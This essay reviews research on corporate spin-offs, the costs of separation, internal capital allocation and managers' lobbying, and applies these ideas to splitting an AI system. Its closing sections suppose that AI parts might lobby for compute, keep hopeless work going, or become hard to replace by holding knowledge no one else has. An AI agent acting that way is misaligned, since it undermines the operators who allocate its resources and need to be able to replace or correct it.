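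Both studies cover the same country from 1975 to 1991, so they probably include many of the same spin-offs and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. In European data, Veld and Merkoulova found an announcement return of 3.57% for completed spin-offs that increased focus and 0.76% for those that did not. Similarly, Gertner and colleagues found that investment improved only when the businesses were unrelated.

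Gains are clearly larger when the businesses are unrelated, but it is probably too strong to say that they appear only then. In the meta-analysis of 26 event studies, samples made up entirely of cross-industry spin-offs earned about 1.3 points more than the rest. The rest included many mixed samples, so the comparison can't show what related spin-offs earn on their own. Arte and Vähämaa found that returns were lower when firms divested related assets, but the correlation was only −0.050. The Nordic study found little sign that focus explained long-run returns.

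Companies also have different reasons for the two kinds of spin-off. Desai and Jain found that firms tend to use spin-offs that don't increase focus to get rid of badly performing subsidiaries. Poor results after these spin-offs may therefore reflect the subsidiary's existing weakness rather than the separation of related businesses. An AI operator that detached its weakest agents would have the same difficulty judging whether the split had worked.

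The new company's industry may also affect how well it does. *Navigating industry conditions* (2026) studied 132 American spin-offs over their first two years and found that market valuations were higher in fast-changing industries and lower where resources were plentiful. One explanation is that an independent company can adapt quickly, and that scarcity forces it to choose its projects carefully. The study included only spin-offs, so it doesn't show whether these companies would have done worse inside their parent companies.

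### What separation costs a company

A division relies on its parent for things such as payroll, legal advice, computer systems and office space. After a spin-off, the new company needs its own, along with a board, auditors and a department to deal with investors. The parent can't immediately shed all the costs of supporting the division it gave up. It may still need the same payroll software and most of the same staff to serve a smaller business. The overheads that remain are called stranded costs.

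Suppose head office services cost 100 a year, of which the departing division paid 30. After the split, the parent cuts its spending by only 10, and the new company spends 35 on its own services. Together they now spend 125. If investors value a lasting cost at ten times its yearly amount, the extra 25 a year lowers the two companies' combined value by 250.

Some of this waste is avoidable. McKinsey warns that copying the parent's departments into the new company tends to leave it with a larger organisation than it needs. The trade magazine article *Is it time to split up?* similarly warns that the successors could become smaller versions of the original, with stranded costs and no new advantages. But the article also warns that changing too much at once can overwhelm the separation.

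Companies often sign transition service agreements, under which the parent keeps running some systems for the new company for a fee. These agreements avoid a sudden gap in service, but they take time to negotiate and keep each side dependent on the other. Supply contracts can take just as much work. McKinsey describes a consumer business whose pricing agreement for raw materials covered more than a dozen markets and took six months to develop. The two companies may also lose discounts they got by buying together.

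According to McKinsey, nearly 45% of separations run late. Only one in four of those that took longer than 18 months succeeded, while those completed within 12 months were almost twice as likely to succeed. McKinsey advises companies to move faster, since a long separation distracts managers and drives staff away. But entanglement may explain part of the link between delay and failure, because deeply entangled businesses take longer to divide and may also have had more to lose by dividing.

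Tax can prevent a split. Veld and Veld-Merkoulova count 102 spin-offs announced in the United Kingdom between 1987 and 2000, and only seven in France over nearly the same period. British tax law deferred any tax on a spin-off. A French company could not find out whether it would owe tax until after the transaction, which probably explains most of the difference. Dutch companies faced both tax and complicated legal procedures until the government relaxed the rules in 1998, after which the telecoms company KPN spun off its postal business.

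### The General Electric break-up

General Electric announced in November 2021 that it would split into three companies. Its medical equipment business became GE HealthCare in January 2023, and its energy business became GE Vernova in April 2024. The remaining company, GE Aerospace, makes jet engines. When it announced the plan, General Electric expected one-off costs of about $2 billion and a tax bill of less than $0.5 billion. The total was roughly 2% of its market value at the time, which is close to the average gain in a company's market value when it announces a spin-off.

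General Electric's split into three companies looked successful for two of them. By mid-2025, GE Vernova's shares had risen to more than four times their price at separation, and GE Aerospace's had also risen steeply. GE HealthCare's had gained much less.

It is hard to say how much of this came from splitting. Data centres needed electricity, so orders for gas turbines and grid equipment surged, and an undivided General Electric would have sold turbines too. Airlines also flew more after the pandemic, which increased revenue from engine maintenance. The company had spent several years selling businesses and paying down debt before it announced the break-up. Separation may have helped each management team respond to its own market, but there is no undivided General Electric to compare the separate companies with.

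People also tend to choose General Electric as an example because it turned out well. When its plan to split was new, an article in Harvard Business Review listed it with those of Kellogg, GSK, IBM and Johnson & Johnson, and said it was too soon to predict how any of them would turn out. The plans that Toshiba and Johnson & Johnson announced in the same month as General Electric did not become models for others. Toshiba's shareholders rejected its plan in 2022, and private investors bought the whole company the next year. Johnson & Johnson separated its consumer business, Kenvue, in 2023. In late 2025 Kenvue agreed to a takeover by Kimberly-Clark at slightly less than its initial public offering price.

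### What separation would cost an AI system

An AI system would avoid some of these costs, since it has no shareholders to tax and both parts could keep copies of its software. No published estimate of the remaining costs appears to exist, but the way such systems run suggests where they would arise.

Hardware is likely to be the largest expense when an AI system splits. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, cost little to store, but a system must load them into its processors' memory to use them. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte. Many agents can share one loaded copy, and processing their requests together makes each request cheaper. Two independent parts would each need their own loaded copy, unless one paid to use the other's.

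Sharing also lets a system handle busy periods with fewer processors. For example, two parts might each need up to 100 processors but rarely be busy at the same time, so a shared pool of 140 is enough. Once they separate, they need 200 in total to guarantee the same service. They could rent each other spare capacity, but they would have to agree on prices and enforce the deal, which brings back the costs of using a market.

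When an AI system splits, both parts could leave with a full copy of its memory and data, but the copies would begin to differ immediately. If one part discovered that a supplier was unreliable, the other wouldn't know unless they had arranged to share such information. Full copies would also double the number of places from which confidential data could leak, and a licence to use somebody else's data might not allow a second holder. Dividing the records avoids these problems, but each part then loses information it may need later.

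Access rights are hard to copy when an AI system splits. If both parts kept the password to the same bank account, each could spend the other's money. Somebody would have to cancel the old credentials and issue new ones, and every customer or service that had trusted the whole system would need to decide whether to trust each part. This resembles transferring contracts in a spin-off, and it might be just as slow for a system with thousands of accounts.

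An AI system might also use something like a transition service agreement, with one part running on the other's servers until it had its own. This might make a split smoother, but it would also delay any benefit that depends on real independence, because the host could still shut the other part down.

Other costs would continue for as long as the parts stayed separate. Each part would need its own security, monitoring and testing, and would have to pay for future training or fall behind. Using 200 processors instead of 140 would alone raise hardware costs by 43%. Companies gain only about 3% on average when they announce a spin-off, so parts facing such an increase would need a much stronger reason to separate than most companies have.

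## Does headquarters send resources to the wrong divisions?

If a conglomerate's headquarters has been funding the wrong divisions, a split could get more out of the same businesses with the same money. By the late 1990s several studies seemed to show that headquarters often did this. Other economists then argued that much of this evidence came from measuring the divisions' prospects badly.

### How headquarters can beat outside investors, or do worse

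Gertner and colleagues trace the case for headquarters to Armen Alchian and Oliver Williamson, who argued around 1970 that headquarters knows more about a company's divisions than outside investors do. This may not hold for every investor, since a bank that supplies most of a company's money also has good reason to study it. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, therefore stresses authority as well as knowledge. Headquarters can order one division to hand its cash to another, which Stein calls winner-picking. A bank can refuse a loan but can't move cash between borrowers in this way. Stein writes, as quoted in Brusco and Panunzi (2005), that "headquarters' job is to pick winners and losers in this competition". Winner-picking can create value even if the company as a whole can't raise more money.

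Suppose two divisions hold 5 units of capital each. The strong division turns each unit into 1.4 and the weak one turns each unit into 1.0. As separate companies, they make 7 + 5 = 12. A good headquarters gives all 10 units to the strong division and makes 14. A headquarters that moves 2 units from the strong division to the weak one makes 4.2 + 7 = 11.2, which is less than the 12 they make separately.

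As a separate company, though, the strong one might borrow from investors who would otherwise have funded the weak one. If it gets 3 of the weak one's units this way, the two companies make 13.2 between them, before the costs of arranging the loan.

| Arrangement | Units in strong division | Units in weak division | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, headquarters picks the winner | 10 | 0 | 14.0 |
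| Two companies, strong one borrows 3 units | 8 | 2 | 13.2 |
| Two companies, no borrowing | 5 | 5 | 12.0 |
| One company, headquarters favours the weak division | 3 | 7 | 11.2 |

How good headquarters must be depends on how well outside investors would do. Suppose that it always gives everything to the division it thinks is stronger, and is right with probability $p$. Its expected output is

$$14p + 10(1-p) = 10 + 4p.$$

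Headquarters beats two isolated companies if it is right more than half the time. To beat two companies that can borrow, it must be right more than 80% of the time. (The example assumes that the tenth unit is as productive as the first. In practice returns usually fall, which makes it less attractive to put everything in one place.)

Winner-picking only requires headquarters to rank projects correctly, so some mistakes do no harm. A headquarters that is 20% too optimistic about every toy project will still choose the best toy project. But if it is too optimistic about toys and too pessimistic about breakfast cereal, it may fund the wrong business. This helps explain why Stein's model implies that headquarters may do better with a small and focused set of projects.

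The opposite view is that conglomerates systematically spend too much in some divisions and too little in others. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* (Scharfstein and Stein, 2000) points out that the reason they would do this is not obvious. Even a selfish chief executive has a reason to fund the best projects, because a more valuable company leaves more for the executive to take. Economists have therefore looked for causes inside the firm, such as lobbying by the managers of weak divisions. If headquarters gives in, the result is corporate socialism, in which weak divisions gain at the expense of strong ones.

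### Early evidence against headquarters

Owen Lamont (1997) looked for a case in which a division's prospects stayed the same while its parent's fortunes changed. He chose 1986, when oil prices fell by more than half, and compared about 40 non-oil divisions of 26 oil companies with similar divisions of companies that depended less on oil. The oil companies' divisions cut investment significantly compared with the others, according to Maksimovic and Phillips's (2006) survey of the field, *Conglomerate Firms and Internal Capital Markets*.

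Lamont's result shows that a company's divisions share a pool of money, but not that headquarters divides it badly. The oil companies had been overinvesting in their other businesses before the oil price fell, so some of the investment cuts may have corrected an earlier mistake. Schnure later questioned whether these companies were short of cash. More than half of them bought back shares in 1986, and their combined cash holdings rose substantially.

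Shin and Stulz (1998) studied a much larger sample of conglomerates from 1980 to 1992. They found that a division's investment rose with the Tobin's q of its own industry but did not respond to the q of the company's other industries. If headquarters sent money to the divisions with the best prospects, a division should have received less when another division's prospects were better. A division's investment also depended more on its own cash flow than on cash from the rest of the company. This dependence was as strong in the divisions with the best prospects as in the others, so headquarters doesn't seem to have protected them when their own cash ran short.

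These results suggest inertia more than corporate socialism, because much of the money stayed in the divisions that had earned it. Scharfstein (1998) fits corporate socialism better. According to Gertner and colleagues, it found that conglomerate divisions invested more than specialist firms in industries with low q and less in industries with high q. The pattern was stronger where top managers owned few shares in the company and so had less to lose from poor investments.

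### The same business before and after a spin-off

All these studies compare divisions with other businesses, which may differ in ways that researchers can't see. Gertner and colleagues instead compared each business with itself before and after it was spun off. They began with 324 American spin-offs from 1981 to 1996 and kept 160, leaving out financial companies and cases in which the parent did not go directly from full ownership to none. Neither side receives cash in a spin-off, so a change in investment is less likely to reflect a sudden change in the business's cash.

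A new company's first annual report includes accounts from its last years as a division. Gertner and colleagues used these to compare the three years before separation with the three years after. Since a division has no share price, they measured its opportunities by the median q of specialists in its industry. They then estimated

$$I_{it} = \beta_{0i} + \beta_1 Q_{it} + \beta_2 (Q_{it} \times B_{it}) + \beta_3 B_{it} + \gamma_t + \varepsilon_{it},$$

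where $I_{it}$ is the capital spending of business $i$ in year $t$ as a share of its assets, $Q_{it}$ is its industry's q, and $B_{it}$ is 1 before the spin-off and 0 after it. The term $\beta_{0i}$ allows each business its own normal level of investment, and $\gamma_t$ allows for good and bad years in the economy. Investment responds to q by $\beta_1$ after the spin-off and by $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ before it. A negative $\beta_2$ therefore means that the business paid less attention to its opportunities while it had a parent.

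The table gives the estimates from the version that also accounts for the profits of the business and its parent.

| Spin-offs | Number | Response to q before | Response to q after | Is the change significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 160 | 0.008 | 0.026 | Yes, at 5% |
| Unrelated to the parent's business | 90 | −0.003 | 0.043 | Yes, at 1% |
| Related to the parent's business | 70 | 0.034 | 0.015 | No |

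For the whole sample, a typical rise in industry q would have increased investment from 8.2% of assets to 8.4% before the spin-off, and to 8.8% after it. Without the adjustment for profits, the change in the whole sample was not statistically significant. The result was much stronger for unrelated businesses, which hardly responded to q before separation. Afterwards, a typical rise in q increased their investment from 8.7% of assets to 9.7%.

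Unrelated businesses also tended to change their investment in the right direction after the spin-off. Relative to their industries, 34 of the 54 in low-q industries cut investment, and about three quarters of those in high-q industries raised it. The improvement was concentrated in the spin-offs that investors had welcomed most when the parent announced them, which suggests that investors saw the change as useful.

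Classifying businesses as related or unrelated took some judgement. Gertner and colleagues counted the bread maker Earthgrains as unrelated to its parent, the brewer Anheuser-Busch, although both use grain and sell to grocers. When they used official industry codes instead, the improvement was smaller but still significant. They had no clear explanation for the result among related businesses. Industry q may be a poor measure of these businesses' opportunities, because a paper maker whose sister division produces lumber may have different opportunities from an independent paper maker.

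The main result might instead mean that newly independent businesses depend more on investors' moods. Companies find it easier to issue shares when share prices are high, so their investment could follow q for that reason alone. Gertner and colleagues doubt this, since companies raise little money from new shares and investors would be unlikely to welcome a spin-off that left a business short of money. But they don't claim to know what caused the improvement. It could have been an end to subsidies between divisions, stronger incentives for managers, or the information in the new company's share price.

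Ahn and Denis (2004), in *Internal capital markets and investment policy*, reached a similar conclusion from 106 spin-offs between 1981 and 1996. Before the spin-offs, the companies traded at a discount and invested less in their high-q divisions than specialists did. Afterwards investment became more efficient and the discount disappeared. The companies whose investment improved most also tended to gain the most value. Gertner and colleagues studied the same years, so the two samples probably share many spin-offs.

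Ahn's doctoral dissertation, *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, found little sign that companies had subsidised their low-q divisions. The main problem was that high-q divisions got too little money. Before the split, each company set its debt and dividend policy to suit its core business, and the same policy also applied to the high-q division. Once separate, the high-q businesses paid less in interest and dividends and had more left to invest. In these cases the harm came from applying one policy to businesses with different needs, which can happen even if headquarters doesn't favour weak divisions.

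The parents may also invest better after a spin-off. *Corporate Spinoffs and Capital Allocation Decisions* (Feldman, 2016) compared 196 companies that carried out 228 spin-offs between 1995 and 2010 with similar companies. The parents' investment in their remaining businesses followed opportunities more closely after the spin-offs. The improvement was largest immediately afterwards and then faded. Companies with a moderate number of businesses gained more than those with few or many.

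Feldman favors the explanation that managers had fewer businesses to think about until new deals and other projects took up their time again. The simpler explanation, that the spin-off removed a business headquarters had been overfunding, fits less well because that benefit ought to last. If Feldman is right, a company might get much the same benefit by giving headquarters more time or staff to judge investments.

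### Did researchers measure opportunities badly?

Nearly all of this evidence relies on a q that researchers borrowed from specialists in the same industry. If $p$ is this borrowed figure and $q$ is the true one, then $p = q + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error. Random error of this kind makes investment look less responsive than it is. In the simplest case, a study that should find a response of $\beta$ finds

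$$\hat{\beta} = \beta \times \frac{\text{Var}(q)}{\text{Var}(q) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)}.$$

Suppose that specialists and divisions both have a true response to opportunities of 0.04. If the variance of the measurement error is a quarter of the variance of true q for specialists, the study will estimate their response as 0.032. If the two variances are equal for divisions, it will estimate theirs as 0.02. Headquarters would then seem to be ignoring good opportunities, even though the two groups differ only in the quality of their data.

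Whited (2001), in *Is It Inefficient Investment that Causes the Diversification Discount?*, used a statistical method designed to allow for this error and found no evidence that conglomerates allocate investment inefficiently. After the correction, the difference between how strongly conglomerates' divisions and specialists responded to q was no longer statistically significant. This removes much of the support for the claim that headquarters generally allocates investment badly, though it does not prove that headquarters allocates it well, because corrected estimates can still miss a real difference.

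Spin-off studies are less exposed to this problem because they use the same measure before and after the split, and an error that stays the same size can't explain a change. Gertner and colleagues also checked whether the businesses had simply become more typical of their industries. The businesses' profits had followed industry profits about as closely before the spin-off as after it, so the change seemed specific to investment.

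Selection is harder to rule out. *Spin-offs, divestitures, and conglomerate investment* (Çolak and Whited, 2007) found important differences between companies that split and a control sample. Maksimovic and Phillips, describing an earlier draft, report that the companies that split were larger and more diversified, and had recently had unexpected shocks to their profits. The divisions they gave up tended to be in fast-growing industries with many takeovers and new share listings. A division in such an industry might start to invest more in line with its opportunities around the time its parent decides to spin it off, even if the spin-off has no effect. Once Çolak and Whited accounted for these differences and for error in q, they found no evidence of improvement.

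Feldman's comparison with similar companies partly answers this, but matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. The improvement after spin-offs therefore looks real, but it is much less certain that the spin-offs caused it.

Maksimovic and Phillips raise another problem with using q. A division of a well-run conglomerate shouldn't respond to its opportunities in the same way as an independent company. If the return on new toy projects rises from 1.1 to 1.3 while cereal projects return 1.4, an independent toy company would invest more, but a good headquarters with little money to spare would still put that money into cereal. The toy division looks unresponsive because headquarters is correctly funding the better projects. Shin and Stulz partly anticipated this by testing whether a division's investment responded to the prospects of other divisions, but they also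 measured those prospects with q.

In a 2002 study, Maksimovic and Phillips avoided q by using census records of American factories, which gave them about 270,000 yearly observations of companies' operations in particular manufacturing industries between 1977 and 1992. They measured productivity by comparing each factory's output with what others in its industry would have made from the same labour, materials, energy and equipment. Productive divisions grew faster, especially when demand in their industry rose. A division grew more slowly if the company's other divisions were more productive, and more slowly still if demand for their products was rising. Winner-picking should produce this pattern, and corporate socialism roughly the reverse.

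They also looked separately at conglomerates that later shed at least a quarter of their lines of business. Before these companies shrank, how fast a division grew did not depend significantly on the productivity of the company's other divisions. Headquarters apparently did not favor strong divisions, but it did not systematically expand weak ones at their expense either.

The 2002 study may explain why the evidence seems to conflict. Most conglomerates could be allocating money reasonably well, with the minority that don't being more likely to break up. Studies of spin-offs would then find poor allocation before the split, while studies of all conglomerates would find little of it. This explanation fits both sets of results, but Maksimovic and Phillips covered only manufacturing, and in their survey they were assessing a dispute in which they had already taken a side.

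### Independent companies misallocate money too

A small drug company with one promising product has a strong reason to keep testing it. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) studied 235 cancer drug candidates that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Some belonged to established companies with several products in development, and others to young companies that had not yet successfully developed one. After the first phase of trials, a company must decide whether to pay for a second, which reveals more about how well the drug works.

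The young companies were more likely to go ahead with the second phase, but their results were much less promising. Their drugs were also less likely to reach the third phase or win approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. Guedj and Scharfstein conclude that the young companies' managers were reluctant to give up their only viable product, while managers with other products were more willing to drop a weak one.

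Established companies may also have been better at choosing drugs or running trials, so organisation might not explain the whole difference. But the pattern was stronger among young companies with large cash reserves. Inexperience alone doesn't explain why companies with more cash tended to make worse decisions, whereas a manager who wants to keep a project alive can use the cash to do so for longer.

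Contracts between companies can cause a similar problem. Guedj's thesis, *The effects of integration and organization on investment decisions and performance* (2005), examined 4,057 drug candidates at 40 large companies, of which 447 came from alliances with smaller companies. The large companies were more selective about continuing their own projects than about continuing alliance projects, even though alliance projects were less likely to succeed. Guedj suggests that rigid contracts kept companies from adjusting when circumstances changed.

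The thesis also contains evidence that headquarters sends money to the wrong divisions. Diversified drug companies tended to invest relatively more in divisions where they were weak and less in those where they were strong. A large company may therefore be good at cancelling a single failing drug and still divide its money badly between areas of medicine. Comparing two cancer drugs is presumably easier than comparing a cancer drug with a vaccine, which would fit Stein's argument for a focused set of projects.

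Maksimovic and Phillips describe a study by Khanna and Tice of how American discount retailers responded when Walmart entered their markets. The study compared 24 independent retailers with 25 discount divisions of diversified companies. The diversified companies decided faster whether to compete or leave, and they moved money away from failing discount divisions. Their discount divisions tended to be more productive to begin with, and most of the companies' other businesses were also in retail. The study is therefore better evidence for keeping related businesses together than for conglomerates in general.

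### Who would allocate compute better?

After an AI system splits, something still has to allocate compute among the parts, so the central allocator's mistakes are a reason to split only if its replacement would do better. In the earlier example, a cautious headquarters that moved only 2 units to the strong division would make 12.8. That is less than the best possible 14 and less than two companies that could borrow would make, but more than two isolated companies would make.

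If each part kept a fixed share of the processors after a split, the parts would be like the two isolated companies. Splitting would then improve allocation only if the central allocator did worse than no reallocation at all. This might happen if it kept sending compute to failing work, but imprecision alone would not be enough.

Parts could also buy compute from one another or from a cloud provider. A part that has to pay for extra processors has a reason to check whether it needs them, and it may know more about its own work than a coordinator does. But it can only bid what it can afford. A part that checks the others' software for security flaws might earn nothing and lose processors to a part that writes advertisements, even if the security work did more for their shared goals. Whoever funded the security part would have to decide how much to give it, which is much the same problem the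 central allocator faces.

Measuring opportunities would be difficult for an AI system too. Suppose that 90 processors in one part complete 900 tasks a day, or 10 each, while 60 processors in another complete 300 equally valuable tasks, or 5 each. An extra processor could still be more useful in the second part. If the first part is already running out of suitable work, another processor there might add only one task a day, compared with four in the second. An allocator that followed the averages would send the processor to the first part, and a headquarters can make the same mistake if it judges the next investment by the value of the whole division.

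A central allocator of compute can check whether it is sending resources to the wrong parts more easily than a corporate headquarters can. It could give each part a few extra processors for an hour, count how many more tasks the part completes, and then move the processors back. A company can't move a factory between divisions that quickly. A central allocator should therefore make fewer lasting mistakes than headquarters does when tasks are short and their results are easy to count. The advantage is smaller for research that takes months, or for a training run that loses much of its value if it stops early.

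Different kinds of work are hard to compare even with good data. An hour's trial might show that extra compute produces either ten software fixes or one protein design, but not which is worth more. The strongest spin-off results also came from unrelated businesses, so a central allocator is probably most likely to do badly when its parts do very different work. This inference rests on disputed evidence about companies, and it applies only if the separate parts would have a better way to compare the work, such as customers who pay for both kinds.

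Independent AI parts might also continue failing projects. A part that can do only one kind of work, and whose goal is to succeed at it, is like a company with a single drug. It may spend its compute on a hopeless approach because it would otherwise have no purpose. A part that kept the original system's goals would have less reason to do this, and could give up its processors when another part had a better use for them. Long contracts for compute could prevent such transfers, as rigid contracts seem to have done in drug alliances.

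The gains from better allocation must cover the cost of separating. In the example, two isolated companies make about 7% more than they would under a headquarters that favours the weak division. Hardware costs were estimated earlier to rise 43% when parts of an AI system stop sharing processors. A 7% gain would not justify that increase unless the parts could cheaply rent each other's idle processors.

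## Why do divisions lobby, and would the parts of an AI do the same?

Headquarters may fund the wrong divisions because their managers persuade it to. Economists call the resulting losses influence costs. These also include the time managers spend lobbying and the harm headquarters does in protecting itself, for instance by refusing to hear any requests and so missing some good ones. *Bargaining costs, influence costs, and the organization of economic activity* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) treats a company's boundaries as another way to limit these costs, since a division that has left can no longer lobby for the others' money. Whether the same logic applies to an AI system depends on why managers lobby, and economists give three main explanations.

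### Managers who fear cuts

*Organizational Prospects, Influence Costs, and Ownership Changes* (Meyer, Milgrom and Roberts, 1992) gives the simplest explanation. When one of a company's units is in decline, headquarters has to decide how far to shrink it, and the people who work there may lose their jobs. They know more about the unit than headquarters does, so they put effort into making its prospects look better than they are. Headquarters expects this and discounts what they say. If they stopped exaggerating, the unit would look worse than it is, so they continue.

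In this model, headquarters sees through the lobbying and divides the money as well as it would have without it, so the company loses only the effort. If 50 managers each spend a day a week defending their unit, the company loses the work of ten full-time managers.

Staff in a growing unit have less reason to lobby because they have no layoffs to fear. Lobbying is also less of a problem, or none at all, in a company with only one line of business. Meyer and colleagues use these differences to explain why companies tend to sell units that are doing badly, and why the buyers are often already in a related business. The pattern has other explanations, though. For example, a buyer that knows the industry may run the unit better.

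### Chief executives who pay with capital

The time managers waste on lobbying doesn't explain why weak divisions would get too much capital. If a company has to give the managers of those divisions something extra to keep them, cash should be cheaper than an unnecessary factory. *The Dark Side of Internal Capital Markets* adds a second conflict of interest, between the chief executive and the shareholders, to explain why the company would give them capital instead.

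In this model, each manager divides working time between running the division and gaining leverage. A manager might cultivate job offers from other companies, or keep such confusing records that nobody else could take over. Managers of weak divisions do more of this, because they give up less by neglecting their work. To keep manager $i$, the chief executive must make sure that

$$w_i + \gamma\,\theta_i k(I_i) \ge g(r_i),$$

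where $w_i$ is the manager's cash wage, $I_i$ is the division's capital and $\theta_i k(I_i)$ is its output. The manager enjoys a small share $\gamma$ of that output as private benefits, such as the prestige of running a big business. On the right, $g(r_i)$ is the value of the best job elsewhere after the manager has spent time $r_i$ looking for one. The chief executive can satisfy a discontented manager with either more cash or more capital, and chooses whichever gives the higher value of

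$$\phi\,[\theta_1 k(I_1) + \theta_2 k(I_2)] - w_1 - w_2.$$

Here $\phi$ is the chief executive's own small share of the benefits from output. Wages count in full because they come out of a budget that the chief executive could otherwise spend on, say, travel.

Suppose that a weak division produces 3 times the square root of its capital, a strong one produces 4 times the square root, and they have 25 units of capital between them. Total output is highest when the weak division gets 9 units and the strong one gets 16, which produces 9 + 16 = 25. If managers enjoy 10% of their division's output, the weak division's manager gets 0.9. If that manager has an outside offer worth 1.2, the chief executive must provide another 0.3 to keep them. The chief executive could pay a wage of 0.3 or move 7 units of capital to the weak division. Moving the capital would raise the weak division's output to 12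 and its manager's benefit to 1.2, but total output would fall to 12 + 12 = 24. A chief executive who also enjoys 10% of total output would lose only 0.1 by moving the capital, compared with 0.3 by paying the wage. An owner who bore the whole loss of 1 would rather pay the wage.

This fits the evidence that weak divisions get more favourable treatment where top managers own few shares. Scharfstein and Stein also analysed the effects of a break-up, leaving aside any benefits of keeping the company whole.

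| Divisions | Who seeks leverage in the undivided company | What a break-up changes |
|---|---|---|
| One weak, one strong | The weak division's manager | Ends the misallocation, but the manager still seeks leverage and now gets cash |
| One weak, one middling | Both managers | The middling division's manager stops, and any misallocation ends |
| Both middling | Neither or both | If both were doing it, both stop |
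| Both weak | Both managers | Nothing |
| One strong, the other strong or middling | Neither | Nothing |

Managers of middling divisions seek leverage only because they expect the other manager to take capital from them. Separation removes that threat, but it doesn't stop a weak division's manager, who would seek leverage in any company. The model therefore suggests that unequal divisions are the best candidates for a split, though Scharfstein and Stein concede that winner-picking might also be most valuable when divisions are unequal.

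### Divisions with little in common

*The Cost of Diversity* (Rajan, Servaes and Zingales, 2000) models a company in which each division can make an investment that helps the whole company or one that mainly helps itself. The result does not depend on a selfish chief executive. *The Diversification Discount and Inefficient Investment* (NBER, 1998), a summary of the research for general readers, uses the example of Gucci. Gucci's handbag and perfume businesses both benefit if each protects the brand, but either could raise its own profits by letting quality slip.

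If the divisions have similar resources and opportunities, their managers are more willing to cooperate, and headquarters can move money to whichever has the better projects. If the divisions are very different, managers are more likely to put themselves first. Headquarters then moves money to the division with worse opportunities to make it more cooperative, which prevents a larger loss even though the transfer looks like a mistake.

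To test this, Rajan and colleagues used 108,050 yearly observations of American companies' divisions from 1979 to 1993. Diversified firms traded at an average discount of 9.6%. They found that firms misallocated more capital when their divisions' opportunities differed more, and that the firms with the most varied opportunities and the worst allocation had the largest discounts.

These results share the weaknesses of other studies that compare conglomerates with specialists and use the specialists' Tobin's q for the conglomerates' divisions. The link between variety and misallocation is therefore suggestive, and doesn't show that bargaining between managers caused the misallocation.

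### What managers do inside real companies

Most studies of conglomerates have to infer lobbying from where the money went. *Opening the Black Box* (Glaser, Lopez-de-Silanes and Sautner, 2010) instead uses five years of internal accounts from one conglomerate with more than 100,000 employees and 20 business units. The accounts show both what headquarters approved for each unit and what the unit spent. Units spent less than their approved budgets nearly 85% of the time, which suggests managers routinely asked for more than they needed.

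On eight occasions during those years, headquarters received a large sum from selling stakes in outside companies, on average about two and a half times the conglomerate's yearly capital spending. These companies were mostly in unrelated businesses, so the sales shouldn't have changed the units' own opportunities. The units' investment still rose by about 40% in the quarters when the money came in, and powerful or well-connected managers increased theirs by about 40% more than their peers did. Glaser and colleagues measured power in six ways, using managers' careers and a survey of their contacts, and the result held for each measure. The published version, *Opening the black box* (2013), adds that the powerful managers overinvested and that their units later performed worse.

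In *Divisional Managers and Internal Capital Markets* (2012), Duchin and Sosyura looked for similar favouritism across large American companies. Their sample, as described in a 2011 draft, covered 1,105 division managers at 224 firms between 2000 and 2008. Managers counted as connected if they had attended the same university as the chief executive, worked with the chief executive at another company or belonged to the same non-profit organisation. After adjustment for the size, performance and opportunities of their divisions, connected managers received 9.2% more capital, or about $5.3 million a year. Formal signs of influence, such as a seat on the board, made no significant difference.

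Some of this gap arose because chief executives appointed people they knew to divisions that already received a lot of capital. To separate this from favourable treatment after the appointment, Duchin and Sosyura studied managers who stayed in the same job when a new chief executive arrived, so that only the connection changed. Favourable treatment had about twice as much effect as the appointments.

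The extra capital wasn't always wasted. At firms with weak governance, connections were associated with less efficient investment and lower firm value. At firms that outside analysts found hard to assess, they were associated with more efficient investment and higher value, perhaps because chief executives could rely on what familiar managers told them. Benz, Demerjian and colleagues (2023) likewise found that more able managers get more capital and that this creates value. So a manager who attracts more capital hasn't necessarily lobbied for it. But two of Obermann et al.'s findings point more to favouritism than to good information. Connected managers were about 40% less likely to be pushed out, and their job security, unlike other managers', had no clear link to their division's performance.

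Finance chiefs are more likely to say that division managers lobby than that they slack off. In *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms* (Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes, 2024), 56% of finance chiefs surveyed at diversified Western European companies agreed that division managers try to influence how headquarters allocates capital. The figure was 67% at companies with unrelated businesses and 48% at those with related ones. Some 71% said division managers knew more about their businesses than headquarters did. Only 11% thought the managers would work harder if their divisions were independent.

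Hoang and colleagues also found that companies demand higher returns from projects to correct for exaggerated forecasts. This is an influence cost too, because a manager who gives an honest forecast may lose a good project.

Managers may also use their influence to prevent a split. In a model by Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006), a manager can make the sale of their division less likely. Schaefer (1998), in *Influence Costs, Structural Inertia, and Organizational Change*, shows how such resistance can block reorganisation until a company's survival is at risk. Some of the companies that suffer most from lobbying may therefore never appear in studies of spin-offs.

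### Would an AI part have anything to lobby for?

In all three models, managers want something other than what is best for the company. Lobbying works better if the managers know things that headquarters doesn't, and if headquarters is willing to give way.

A designer could try to build AI agents that have no separate interests. *An Economy of AI Agents*, by Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh, argues that although most people dislike work, a designer can choose an AI agent's rewards so that it has no reason to shirk. Nobody would then need to monitor its effort, which would remove one of the costs that limit the size of firms.

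However, the survey of finance chiefs suggests that shirking is the smaller problem. A manager who works 70 hours a week may lobby harder than a lazy one, because a bigger budget allows a bigger project. A narrow goal could lead an AI agent to lobby for the same reason. Hadfield and Koh note that developers typically train agents on goals such as the number of customers served, and that nobody can be sure what an agent is really optimising. An agent that aims to serve as many customers as possible benefits from every extra processor, even if another part of the system could make better use of it.

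AI agents lack some of the leverage that managers have. An agent can't usually threaten to join a competitor, and its operator can replace it with an identical copy. But an agent could become hard to replace if it alone knew how its part of the work functioned. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of agents that tried to build a computer game together. Agents using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, avoided clashes mainly by keeping to their own files. Nothing suggests they were trying to gain leverage, but removing one of them without keeping a copy of its memory might still have set the project back.

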